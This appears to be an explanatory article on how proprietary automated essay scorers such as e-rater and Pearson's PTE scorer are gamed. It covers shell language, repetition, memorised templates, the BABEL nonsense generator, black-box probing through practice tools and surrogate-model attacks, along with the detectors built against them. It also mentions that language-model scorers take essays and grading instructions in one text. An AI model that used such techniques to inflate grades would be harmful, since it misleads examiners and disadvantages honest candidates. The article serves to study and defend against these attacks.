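# Black-Box Attacks on Proprietary Automated Essay Scoring Systems

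## What is an automated essay scorer, and whose work does it grade?

An automated essay scorer is a computer program that grades writing. Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, argued for the idea in 1966 and had a working program, Project Essay Grade, by 1968, but computing was then too expensive for anyone to use it. Commercial scorers followed in the late 1990s. Today they grade written answers in Texas schools and supply part of the grade on the GRE, a test for admission to US graduate schools, and on TOEFL and PTE Academic, two English tests that universities accept.

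Most scorers are closed products whose vendors publish a general description but keep the model secret. Someone who wants an undeserved grade, or a researcher who wants to know whether that is possible, has to work without access to the model. How far they can get depends on how the scorer determines a grade.

### How human grades become a program

To build an automated essay scorer, developers have human readers grade a sample of essays, then train a statistical model to reproduce those grades from the text.

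The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how answers on STAAR, the state's standardised school exam, are scored. Students first answer new questions in a trial that does not count. Educators agree on a grade for each of a selection of the answers, then pick the ones that best illustrate each point on the rubric (the written grading criteria). Human readers train on those examples, and developers fit the scorer to the grades from the trial. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported a sample of 3,000 responses, which went through two rounds of human scoring.

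Developers always hold back some graded answers to test the scorer on writing it has never processed. In Texas, they held back 15% in spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. They also refitted every model on answers from the live exam so that the final grades would reflect how students had written that spring. ETS follows much the same order for TOEFL, with a fairness review before the scorer goes live, according to its *Our human-in-the-loop process for scoring* (2024).

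The fitting uses the grade a reader gave an essay, not the reader's reason for giving it. If essays with good arguments also tend to be long, a rule that rewards length will reproduce many of the top marks that readers gave for argument.

### Three ways to compute a grade

The oldest design is a weighted sum of measured features. The usual example is e-rater, the scorer of ETS, the nonprofit company that runs the GRE and TOEFL. In its basic form the predicted grade is

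grade = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is something the program measures in the essay, such as grammatical errors per word, average word length or the rarity of the vocabulary. Each w is a weight, which linear regression chooses to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and human grades in the sample. One group of e-rater features compares an essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays at each grade, so an essay scores higher if it uses the words that highly graded essays used. Early versions needed a separate formula for every essay question. Attali and Burstein, in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, presented a version that used a small set of features and a single model for all the questions in a test, and experts could set all the weights by judgment.

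The current TOEFL scorer also works from measured features. *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of sentences, sentence variety, word frequency and similarity to the question as examples. When the task is to write an email, the scorer uses hedge words and modal verbs (could, might) as indicators of politeness. The manual does not give the features' weights.

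A neural network can learn to grade from the text itself, without a list of features. The program splits the essay into words and fragments of words, turns each into a string of numbers, and passes these through many layers of arithmetic to produce a grade. During training, the developer's software compares that grade with the human one, works out how each of the network's weights (often many millions) contributed to the error, and adjusts them all to reduce it, repeating this over the whole sample. Developers usually start from a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Such scorers tend to match human grades more closely than weighted sums do, because they can pick up patterns of meaning that counts don't capture. They can also pick up patterns unrelated to quality, and developers can't simply look up which features the network uses, because nobody chose them.

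The Texas scorer combines measures of writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variation, with features that reflect what the answer means, so it does not fit neatly under either heading. It grades essays on two traits, ideas and language conventions. For each trait, it runs two models, one fitted to the first human reader's grades and one to the second's, and combines their outputs into a single score.

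The newest design uses a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The operator may skip training on graded essays and simply write a prompt containing the rubric, the essay question, the student's essay and perhaps a few graded samples. The model then returns a grade. Setting up such a scorer takes minutes, but the model receives the essay and the grading instructions in the same text, which creates a weakness that the other two designs do not have.

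### Measuring agreement with human graders

Developers judge a scorer by how closely its grades match human ones, and the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It is 1 when the two sets of grades are identical and 0 when they match no better than chance. The formula is

QWK = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the human gave grade i and the machine gave grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each grader kept the same total for each grade but assigned the grades to essays at random. Squaring the difference between the two grades makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one.

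Suppose a human and a machine grade the same ten essays from 1 to 3, and each gives three 1s, four 2s and three 3s. They agree on eight essays. On the other two, the machine gives a 3 where the human gave a 2 and a 2 where the human gave a 3, so the squared differences add up to 2. If the grades were matched at random, on average 4.8 essays would differ by one point and 1.8 by two points, for an expected sum of 4.8 × 1 + 1.8 × 4 = 12. QWK is therefore 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. If the machine instead gave a 3 where the human gave a 1 and a 1 where the human gave a 3, the graders would still agree on 80% of the essays, but the squared differences would add up to 8 and QWK would drop to 0.33.

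A scorer can also have a high QWK while often disagreeing slightly with human graders. On a random sample of Texas essays from spring 2024, the Texas Education Agency reported QWKs between 0.81 and 0.92, well above its 0.70 pass mark. The scorer and the human graders gave the same score only 49% to 61% of the time, on scales that run to 4 points for conventions and 6 for ideas. Most of the disagreements were by one point.

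ETS reports ordinary correlation for TOEFL. Manna and colleagues give 0.86 between the writing scorer and human raters, and 0.85 between two human raters. The comparison slightly favors the machine, because its scores are compared with the average of two raters, which varies less than a single rater's grade.

### The two public datasets

Researchers outside the companies rely heavily on two public collections of graded essays. One comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation, a US charity. Its 201 participants tried to predict the human grades on thousands of essays answering eight questions. The competition ranked them by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), and the ASAP essays have been a standard test bed since.

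A parallel trial ran nine vendors' scorers on part of the same data, and its investigators reported that the machines were as reliable as people. Critics have strongly contested this. Five of the eight sets consisted of paragraphs, not essays, and human readers had graded four of them for content only. In four sets, the official grade was the higher of the two human grades, which gave an advantage to machines that could round up. Some vendors had also agreed to take part only if nobody ran statistical tests on the results.

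PERSUADE 2.0 is newer and more uniform. It holds more than 25,000 argumentative essays written by US students in grades 6 to 12 in response to 15 essay questions. Each essay has an overall grade from 1 to 6 and labels marking its claims, evidence and other parts of the argument. Anyone can download the two collections and train a scorer on them, but outsiders can't get most of the essays that vendors use to train their own scorers.

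### Why agreement says little about essays written to deceive

All these agreement figures come from essays by people who were trying to write well. Essays written to exploit the scorer are rare or absent in the sample, and a few of them would barely change QWK. If the worked example were scaled up to 10,000 essays, with QWK still at 0.833, and ten students who deserved a 1 tricked the machine into giving them a 3, QWK would fall to 0.830.

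Test agencies also tend to remove unusual responses before they measure how well a scorer performs. The Texas figures exclude every response that the scorer or a human had flagged as off-topic, copied, too short or otherwise odd. This is reasonable for measuring how well the scorer applies the rubric to normal work, but the figures describe only that work.

*Improving performance of automated scoring*, a 2013 Pearson paper, notes that each feature has an expected range of values because developers train a scorer on a representative sample. Within that range, features correlate with quality, but the correlation the scorer learned may not hold outside it, or where someone has raised a feature without raising the quality.

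AI-written essays test this, though nobody designed them as an attack. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, describes an ETS study in which e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than trained human raters did. In human writing, clean grammar and clear organisation usually come with sound reasoning, so e-rater is weighted to use polish as a sign of thought. Language models produce the polish whether or not the reasoning is there. Hao, a research director at ETS, regards this as a change in the conditions for which ETS built e-rater, not as a flaw in it. That may be fair to the engineers, but the scores were still too high.

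An adversarial example is an essay that someone has written or altered to fool the scorer, and that gets a higher grade than its quality deserves. Suppose a careful reader would give 2 out of 6 to a weak essay on whether schools should ban phones. Its writer swaps plain words for longer ones until the average word grows from four letters to five, which makes the prose stiffer but leaves the argument unchanged. If the scorer is a weighted sum with a weight of 0.8 on average word length (an invented figure), the predicted grade rises by 0.8, probably enough to turn the 2 into a 3.

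The type of attack depends on what the writer knows beforehand. In a white-box attack, the writer has access to the scorer's internals. They can read the 0.8 from the formula and choose the edits that take the least effort. With a neural network, they can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the grade changes with each small change in the input. In a black-box attack, the writer can't see the internals, but they can submit essays, look at any scores that come back, and use public information such as a published list of features. The phone essay's writer might submit both versions and find that the second scores higher without learning why.

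### Where machine grades count today

The big language and admissions tests all combine human and machine grades, but in different ways. On PTE Academic, every response gets a machine score. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, human experts also mark the content of seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, and a second human decides when the first and the machine disagree. In the TOEFL version ETS has used since January 2026, human raters step in when the scorer's confidence is low and regularly review a random sample of the other responses.

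E-rater's role in GRE grading is less clear. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe a rule that used e-rater only as a check. If its score was close to a single human reader's, the human score stood. If not, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, then argued for counting the machine score towards the grade. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) confirms that essays receive an e-rater score but gives no rule for combining it with the human one. According to *Who grades the GRE essays?*, by the test-preparation company Magoosh, ETS averages the two scores when they agree closely and otherwise replaces e-rater's score with a second human's. If that is right, fooling e-rater can now change a GRE grade slightly, which it could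 not do directly under the older rule.

Texas relies on automated scoring far more. Cambium Assessment, a testing company, supplied the scorer in the 2023–24 school year, and Pearson provided data from the human grading. The scorer grades every English-language written answer first. At least a quarter then go to human readers, whose grade is final. These are a random tenth, plus answers that look unusual or on which the scorer's grade seems unlikely to match a person's. In spring 2024, the scorer alone graded about 72% of 9.69 million reading and language arts responses.

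Those grades can determine whether a student graduates or has to take remedial hours, and they count toward the A–F ratings of schools and districts. Eight districts were due to operate under state control in the 2026–27 school year, six of them because of consecutive failing ratings, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). Three shorter tests will replace STAAR in 2027–28.

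Schools' requests to regrade written answers on the reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026, Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. Human readers did all the regrading, and the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, 58% of them first graded by computers.

These are disputes about accuracy, and they contain no evidence of attacks. They are not even strong evidence against the machine. If the 2024 proportions still held in 2026, computer-only grades made up about 72% of the total and only 58% of the corrections, though districts choose which tests to send in, so the corrections are no random sample. Fewer than 0.5% of all written reading answers changed. The growth in requests has several possible causes too. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability,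 credits greater awareness of automated scoring and of the review process, spread by superintendents talking to each other and by media coverage, while Rachel White, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, sees teachers who increasingly disagree with the scores. Some districts also said that free automatic regrading of near-miss students had left them money to submit more of the others. (A separate correction in September 2026, which gave about 27,200 students extra credit, did not involve the scorer at all, as Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) makes clear.)

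The rescoring figures would also be unlikely to reveal any attack, because a successful attack makes a grade too high, and districts request rescoring when they think a grade is too low. They pay $50 a test if the grade does not change.

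## Why would anyone try to fool one, and has it happened?

Machine grades can have serious consequences. A Texas student may need a passing score to graduate, and a weak GRE essay can count against an application to graduate school. English tests matter even more for many candidates. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, a paper from Pearson, note that the results affect access to jobs, education and residency. Someone whose visa depends on a few points has a strong reason to try anything that might gain them.

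Looking for ways to fool a scorer is worthwhile because scorers measure stand-ins for good writing. Ellis Page, who built the first scorer, called the qualities readers care about, such as diction and fluency, "trins" (for intrinsic), and their measurable stand-ins "proxes" (for approximations). Length is a prox because readers tend to give longer essays higher grades, as Viadero (1995) explained in *Making the Grade*, an article on Page's program. A writer can raise a prox without improving the trin. Attali and Burstein mention a common finding that a scorer based on length alone would agree with human readers almost as well as those readers agree with each other. Such a scorer would be useless in an exam because anyone who typed fast enough would get a top grade.

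Candidates can also prepare much of what a scorer rewards before they know the question. ETS compared two versions of e-rater for the GRE, using up to 3,000 essays on each of 252 questions. One version used only features of form, such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary level, and weighted them the same way for every question. The other was specific to each question and also compared an essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, report that the form-only version correlated with a human reader's grades at 0.76 on one type of question and 0.79 on the other, while the version that included content reached 0.79 and 0.80. ETS adopted the simpler version for the revised GRE. The result suggests that a passage with the right form will earn credit under almost any question, unless a separate check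 catches it.

### Gaming and ordinary preparation

Test designers call the skill they want to measure the construct. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) defines construct-irrelevant factors as features of a response that are unrelated to that skill. When a candidate exploits such features on purpose, researchers call it a construct-irrelevant response strategy. *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014) applied the term to automated scoring.

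Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, list the strategies they know of at ETS and elsewhere. Students repeat paragraphs, swap plain words for sophisticated ones, reuse words from the essay question, add general academic vocabulary, copy from other people's answers or the internet, and submit computer-generated essays. They also pad essays with "shell language", phrases that organise an argument and would fit an essay on any subject, such as "the first reason for this position is".

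A strategy of this kind is only an attempt, and not every attempt produces an adversarial example.

The line between gaming and honest preparation is blurry. Language teachers also have students memorize linking phrases, and a student who uses them to connect their own ideas shows a skill the test should reward. The definition of gaming that Samant and colleagues adopt therefore requires that the strategy "misrepresent or obscure a test taker's true ability". They don't count every off-topic answer as gaming, because the candidate may have misunderstood the question or typed into the wrong box.

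### Page and Petersen's reply to the objection

Page raised the problem himself in 1966, when he asked whether a shrewd student could put in the proxies and get the grade. In 1995 he and Nancy Petersen called this the "defensive objection" to automated scoring. As Attali and Burstein describe it, the objection is that a scorer may work only when everyone writes in good faith, and that playful or hostile students will write "bad faith" essays the computer can't detect.

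Viadero reported a playful attempt to fool a scoring system by Nicolas Wright, a student who had tried Page's program. He got a high score for a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would be too dangerous for children because of rabid aardvarks and the sharks and tsunamis in its swimming pools.

According to Viadero, Page and his colleagues answered that most students in a real exam would write in good faith, because few would want to risk failing, and that the computer could flag crank essays for a person to review. As a further precaution, Page said that at least one human judge should, for the time being, look at every essay the computer graded. The team also planned to keep the program's variables secret so that teachers could not coach students to raise them.

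Vendors still rely on both answers. Vantage Learning, which sells a scorer called IntelliMetric, says it is designed for "legitimate responses that represent a good faith effort". If a response is unlike those in its training sample, the program typically returns a message that it can't give a score.

Page and Petersen's first answer, fear of failing, deters people who expect to pass, but it is weaker for those who expect to fail. If a candidate has a 10% chance of reaching the required score honestly, and a memorised text would work one time in three (both figures are invented), the memorised text more than triples the chance of success. A candidate whose memorised text fails is usually no worse off than after an honest attempt, unless the test company imposes a further penalty. Their second answer deals with cranks, whose essays a human reader can easily recognise, but someone who needs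 the grade will try to write an essay that looks ordinary.

The evidence comes from studies that invite people to fool a scorer, demonstrations by critics, and essays from real exams. The first two can show that a scorer can be fooled, but nobody taking part has a grade at stake, and critics naturally choose the most embarrassing cases. The best-known demonstration is the BABEL generator, a program that writes high-scoring nonsense. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman presents it as proof that proxies can earn any paper a high score, however incoherent it is. Researchers need essays from real exams to find out what candidates do when their grade depends on the result.

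### The writers who set out to stump e-rater

ETS itself organised the best-documented invited attempt. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked writing experts and others to trick e-rater. Five years later, Attali and Burstein knew of no other published study that had tested the defensive objection directly.

The 27 participants included undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing assessment specialists. They had a large advantage over an ordinary candidate because ETS had described e-rater's general approach and specific techniques to them, including particular cue words that affected its analysis. Each participant received two of four GRE questions. For each question, they were to write one essay that e-rater would grade too high and one that it would grade too low, and to explain why they expected this. Not everyone wrote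 all four essays, and the total came to 63.

Two trained readers then graded every essay on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6, with 0 for an off-topic answer. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what any particular writer was trying to do. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection gives the results:

| | The two human readers | E-rater and a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 52% | about 34% |
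| Within one point | 92% | about 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 with one reader, 0.37 with the other |

The human readers largely agreed on how to grade these strange essays, but e-rater's grades correlated only weakly with theirs. On ordinary GRE essays, the grades from a later version of e-rater had a correlation of almost 0.8 with a human reader's.

Inflating a grade was much easier than deflating one. Writers meant 30 of the essays to score too high, and 26 of them did (87%). They meant 24 to score too low, and only 10 did (42%). They made no prediction for the other nine. Of the 26 inflated essays, 20 scored at least one point above the readers' average, and eight of those scored at least two points above it. No essay scored more than two points below the average.

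Crude repetition worked best. Some writers pasted in the same paragraphs several times. Others repeated a single paragraph but reworded the first sentence, substituted a few key words and reordered the remaining sentences. Faulty logic and rambling also worked if the essay had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

One likely reason for the lopsided result is that a writer can inflate a grade just by adding something that e-rater measures. To deflate a grade, they must write a good essay that lacks the measured signs of good writing, which good essays usually have. But the 87% probably overstates how much the tricks achieved. Six of the 26 successes were by half a point, a gap that can arise when two readers differ by one. The study had no comparison group of weak essays written without tricks, and Powers and colleagues suggested in related work that e-rater tended to bunch its grades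 in the middle of the scale, which would raise the grades of some bad essays without any trick. Gains of two or three points are harder to explain that way.

Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail to grade accurately if a high-stakes test used it alone. ETS later added flags for the kind of repetition that had fooled e-rater, and flagged essays go directly to human readers. Other filters pick out essays that share very little vocabulary with the question. Page and Petersen had proposed this approach, which is a reasonable defence against known tricks. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, who work at ETS, accept that developers can never anticipate every strategy and may have to react quickly to new ones. They call this a cat-and-mouse game that is especially common in standardised testing.

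### Memorised templates in a live English test

The clearest public evidence that real candidates try to fool a scorer comes from Pearson. Samant and colleagues studied essays written for its English test, PTE.

The simplest way to game an essay test is to memorise a whole essay that has scored well. This fails if the test draws on a large pool of questions, since the right one may never come up. A template avoids that problem because it is a memorised essay with gaps, which the candidate fills with words that suit the question. The fixed part supplies advanced vocabulary, linking phrases, varied sentences and nearly perfect grammar, all written by someone else. If a template raises the score, security researchers would call it a universal attack, meaning a text or rule that someone can prepare in advance and use on many essays. Samant and colleagues write that an online search for PTE templates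 brings up forums, influencers and test-preparation companies that promise a high score.

So some candidates do submit deceptive essays when the stakes are high, and Page and Petersen's first answer does not hold for them. How much they gain is unclear. Samant and colleagues attribute the spread of templates to "early successes", but they don't compare the scores of candidates who used templates with what the same candidates would have scored without them.

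Pearson responded with a second program that runs alongside the scorer and looks for templates. To train it, experts labelled 319 PTE essays as showing little or no templating, some, or a significant amount. Only the last group counted as positive, because many candidates had started from a template and then added a good deal of their own writing.

The detector has a list of known templates, cut into smaller pieces because candidates mix parts of several. It moves through an essay a few words at a time and compares them with those pieces and with the text of the question. It allows for small changes by using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. Text that matches neither source counts as the candidate's own. The detector then calculates how many words, and what percentage of the essay, fall outside the template matches, outside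 the question matches, and outside both. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, uses those six numbers to classify the essay.

Samant and colleagues trained the model on 213 of the essays and tested it on the other 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 heavily templated essays, a recall (the share of such essays it caught) of 58%. It flagged none of the other 51, so its precision (the share of flagged essays that were heavily templated) was 100%. They chose a strict threshold, which made the model miss more templated essays, because a false alarm can lead to an honest candidate being denied a visa. Some of the missed essays contained templates that weren't on the list, and in others the experts had been stricter than the model.

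Perfect precision on so small a sample is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a detector that wrongly flagged 6% of acceptable essays would still make no mistakes on a set of 51 about one time in 20. However, Pearson has people check a sample of the flagged essays when it sets the threshold for live use.

### Why the detector goes out of date

After Pearson released the first version, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. The researchers doubted that candidates had given up on templates, and when they looked at recent essays and social media, they found new templates in circulation. Influencers were telling their followers that the algorithm had changed. Detections jumped after each later release, then declined again as word spread. Samant and colleagues compare this to spam filtering, where senders also change their messages once a filter starts to catch them.

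The detector uses a separate list of templates so that staff can add a new one as soon as they find it, without retraining the model. A neural network trained directly on the essays would tend to learn the particular templates in its sample and miss new ones. Staff find templates through web and social media searches, human scorers, and an automatic process that Samant and colleagues do not describe.

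The pressure seems to have changed what coaches recommend. In online videos, they increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that candidates must write on the topic, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid errors in what they add. Page predicted something close to this in 1995, when he told Viadero that the only tips a coaching company could give would be ones like "stay on the subject". But it took a detector and repeated updates to change the advice, and a candidate who follows it may still be borrowing much of the essay.

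### Would a human reader notice?

Page and Petersen's second answer depends on a person recognising the odd essay when it arrives, which is hard with templates. In a separate exercise at Pearson, 4,000 responses were each read twice and labelled as templated or not templated. The two readings agreed on 77% of them, for a kappa of 0.45 (equivalent to QWK when there are only two labels). Samant and colleagues explain that a rater who meets a template for the first time usually gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and recognises it only after seeing nearly identical wording several more times. The readers in the e-rater study had an easier job because they only had to notice that an essay was bad. A templated essay may read quite well even though the candidate didn't write most of it. A program that compares each essay with a long list of templates is better placed to detect this than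 a person who reads one essay at a time.

Human readers can still limit the damage if their grades count. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues ran a shell-language detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays, then had a selection graded again. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. Human grades determined GRE essay scores at the time, so the result suggests that shell language did not sway the readers, but it does not show how e-rater alone would have scored the essays.

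There are hints that e-rater gave some essays too much credit. ETS found that it scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. According to TOEFL Resources, a website for teachers and test takers, ETS research on GRE essays suggested that e-rater might be overscoring essays with a lot of shell text, which human raters treated neutrally. ETS had by then used e-rater only as a check on the human grade, and *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports that this kept the gap from harming candidates' results.

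That gap is not a measure of cheating. ETS's researchers also thought that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, overvalued long essays and sometimes undervalued content, any of which could favour one group of honest writers over another. The pattern also differs between tests. On the GRE it did not extend to Taiwan, but The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which e-rater inflated TOEFL essay scores for students from Taiwan as well as China, Korea and Hong Kong.

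ETS regarded memorised answers as a problem on the GRE. It responded partly by writing variants of existing questions that require the candidate to address one specific aspect of the topic, so that a general answer learned in advance no longer fits.

In 2020, Beigman Klebanov and Madnani described PTE as scored by machine alone. Human experts now also mark the content of its essays, which brings the test closer to Page's original precaution.

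### How common is it?

Nobody outside the testing companies can say how often test-takers game automated essay scorers. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani write that students "can and do" game them, but give no rate. Samant and colleagues plot the share of PTE essays that their detector flagged over several months, but they omit the percentages and dates to protect proprietary information.

In Samant and colleagues' exercise with 4,000 responses, about 71% were labelled as templated in each reading. This figure can't be generalized to all PTE candidates, because they don't explain how they chose the responses, and people who build a detector often collect extra examples of what they want to detect.

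Even the hidden percentages would not show how many candidates were gaming the test. The detector missed two in five heavily templated essays in its own evaluation, and it misses more as candidates switch to templates not yet on its list. A low rate could therefore mean that few candidates were gaming the test, or that many were using new templates.

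## Why does a closed product make black-box attacks the ones that matter?

Candidates in an exam can't open the scorer and read its weights. Kanopka and Lang, two researchers at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, drew a conclusion from this in *Adversarial Examples for Neural Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2019). Most scorers are proprietary, they wrote, so anyone who worries about adversarial examples in real exams has to consider the ones that black-box attacks produce. Laid out in full, the argument is:

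1. Most scorers are closed products.
2. A white-box attack needs the scorer's internals, and test takers can't get those for a closed product.
3. Adversarial examples are therefore a practical concern only if someone can find them from outside.

Kanopka and Lang state the first step and the last, and take the middle one for granted.

### Do the premises hold?

The exams with the highest stakes use closed scorers, such as those of ETS, Pearson, Vantage Learning and Cambium. Some other scorers are open. edX, the online course provider founded by MIT and Harvard, released the code of its scorer, EASE, and several of the best programs in a follow-up to the ASAP competition, on grading short answers, were open source. Higgins and Heilman tried simple tricks on three of those programs. According to the summary in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow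 and Flor, 2018), the effect varied greatly between programs, and nobody could have estimated it from the design alone. An operator can also build a scorer around a language model that anyone can download. An attacker then has the same model but not the operator's instructions for it.

The second premise is about a candidate acting alone. A vendor's staff and contractors see more than a candidate does, and officials who check the vendor's work may too. If the weights leaked to a coaching company, it could work out a universal attack and sell it to thousands of people. However, the known cases of gaming did not need a leak. ETS itself briefed the writers who tried to stump e-rater, and PTE candidates get templates from social media.

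A bigger difficulty is that an attacker can have partial access to a scorer. Kanopka and Lang point out that someone who knows or guesses a scorer's features can tailor an attack to it. If the scorer is a weighted sum, knowing the features gives an attacker most of what they need. The writer of the phone essay only has to know that the weight on average word length is above zero, not that it is 0.8. A neural scorer has no list of features to publish, which Kanopka and Lang count as some protection. They don't rely on it, because researchers have fooled image-recognition networks without any access to them.

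Only black-box attacks can be run directly on a closed scorer, but white-box methods are still relevant. "Black-box" describes only the attacker's access to the target, so an attacker can build a surrogate scorer, use its gradients to craft attacks, and then try them on the target. Kanopka and Lang built their own scorer with this in mind.

### What vendors hide and what gets out

Vendors usually don't disclose the weights, the code that measures each feature, or the essays and human grades they trained on. They also hide how their filters set aside unusual essays and the thresholds at which those filters act. Much of the rest is public.

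Test companies publish research reports to show that their scores are valid. Cahill and colleagues list 12 features of the 2016 version of e-rater, including three new ones for grammaticality, coherence and the use of source material. *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016), another ETS report, finds that some of e-rater's warning flags are more consistent than others at picking out essays that a human would grade differently from e-rater. The flags mark essays for repetition, straying off topic, restating the question, extreme length and a structure the program can't parse.

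ETS has published warnings about likely tricks. *The Fraud of Computer Scoring on the Common Core Exams*, a Network for Public Education post critical of machine grading, quotes one from 2013.

Patents disclose methods too, since an inventor has to describe an invention to protect it. In December 2023, ETS received a patent on the filter for computer-generated nonsense described in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2023). The abstract explains how the filter's developers compare feature values in nonsense essays and honest ones, but it doesn't give the settings of the filter ETS uses.

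Exam boards also publish rubrics and graded sample essays to show candidates what to aim for, and an attacker can learn the same things from them.

Attackers can learn the most from practice tools, because these tools return scores. When the BABEL project began, anyone could pay a website called Score It Now to have e-rater grade practice GRE essays. The blog post *Why ETS Might Not Want to Let Les Perelman In* (ncarbone, 2014) describes using a version of e-rater through a paid account with WriteCheck, a service from the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin. According to TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes*, ETS has also licensed e-rater to KMF, a Chinese test-preparation site that gives students there very cheap access. Those students can submit an essay, change it and submit it again.

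One person can put the public material together. yangdanny97 (2020), a blogger who was due to take the GRE and disliked the idea of a machine grading the essay, read about how such scorers work, partly on ETS's own website, and concluded that flaws in e-rater let writers inflate their scores.

### A nonsense generator built from published research

The best-known attack on closed scorers is the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programs at MIT, wrote it in 2014 with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. Supporters of automated scoring had been telling Perelman that expert writers could fool a scorer but students could not. He decided to try with another computer, which he describes in *BABEL Generator* as "something less intelligent than any student".

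The team based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's account of e-rater, so BABEL uses the long, rare words that e-rater rewards. The user types one to three keywords, and the program assembles sentences at random from a grammar (a set of rules for which kinds of word can follow which) and adds linking phrases between them. The result is meaningless, but it has correct spelling, mostly sound syntax and words loosely related to the topic.

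The students and Perelman finished in four weeks, meeting once a week. Perelman reports that the essays got high scores from all four scorers the team could access: e-rater, EASE, LightSide and My Access, the classroom version of Vantage Learning's IntelliMetric. The evidence for most of these is thin. Curmudgucation's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays* mentions an essay on privacy that scored 5.4 out of 6 on a product it doesn't name.

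The figures for e-rater are much better. The team paid for practice tests on Score It Now, each with two GRE essays. BABEL normally writes about 500 words, so for most submissions they generated two texts from the same keywords and shuffled the paragraphs together. Perelman lists 38 scores on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6, which can be grouped by length:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
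|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–899 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 900–999 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 |

The essays averaged 5.3, and none scored below 4. One program wrote them all in the same style, so length probably explains the rise from 4s to 6s, though this was not a controlled experiment.

Another essay, at 1,071 words, received a 0 and a warning that it was too long for e-rater to score accurately. The filter worked, but the team also learned from the warning roughly what the length limit was. All the later essays in Perelman's list are under 1,000 words.

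This attack was fully black-box, since the team had only public descriptions and returned scores. It would not have worked on the real GRE, where a human also reads every essay and would reject this kind of text at once. BABEL showed how e-rater behaves when it grades alone.

### ETS's detector and Perelman's answer

Four years later, Cahill and colleagues at ETS replied. They used BABEL to generate more than 100,000 essays on 100 exam questions from five writing tasks, two from a graduate admissions test, two from an English test and one from a test for trainee teachers. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5 and raised no warning on any of them. The 2016 version gave many more 3s on three of the tasks, but its grades barely changed on the teachers' test and did not change on one of the English tasks, a summary of two sources. Cahill and colleagues accept that the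 scores were still much higher than the essays deserved. They add that in a live high-stakes exam, such an essay would go to further readers because of the gap between e-rater's score and the human reader's, and e-rater's score would usually be discarded.

They then trained a random forest on e-rater's own features to distinguish BABEL essays from real essays with similar e-rater scores. It made no mistakes on the 41,260 held-out essays. Detection was easy because BABEL's words were so rare that its vocabulary values did not overlap with those of real essays on any of the five tasks. E-rater still gives credit for such values because its weighted sum includes no check on whether any real essay has them.

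A detector used in exams must also avoid flagging honest candidates. This one flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams. (The abstract gives 76, but that figure covers only the summary task.) Human readers had given 89 of the 90 a grade of 1 or judged them unscorable, and had given the other a 2, so false alarms would have done little harm.

Perfect accuracy on BABEL's output is little evidence of how well detection would work on a generator that uses more common words. The paper's second measure is more interesting because nonsense scores low on it even if the words are ordinary. It represents each content word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and averages the similarity over all pairs of words in the essay. Words that don't belong together lower the average. On four tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least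 cohesive real ones. On the summary task, the two groups overlapped considerably, so a threshold would miss nonsense or flag real essays.

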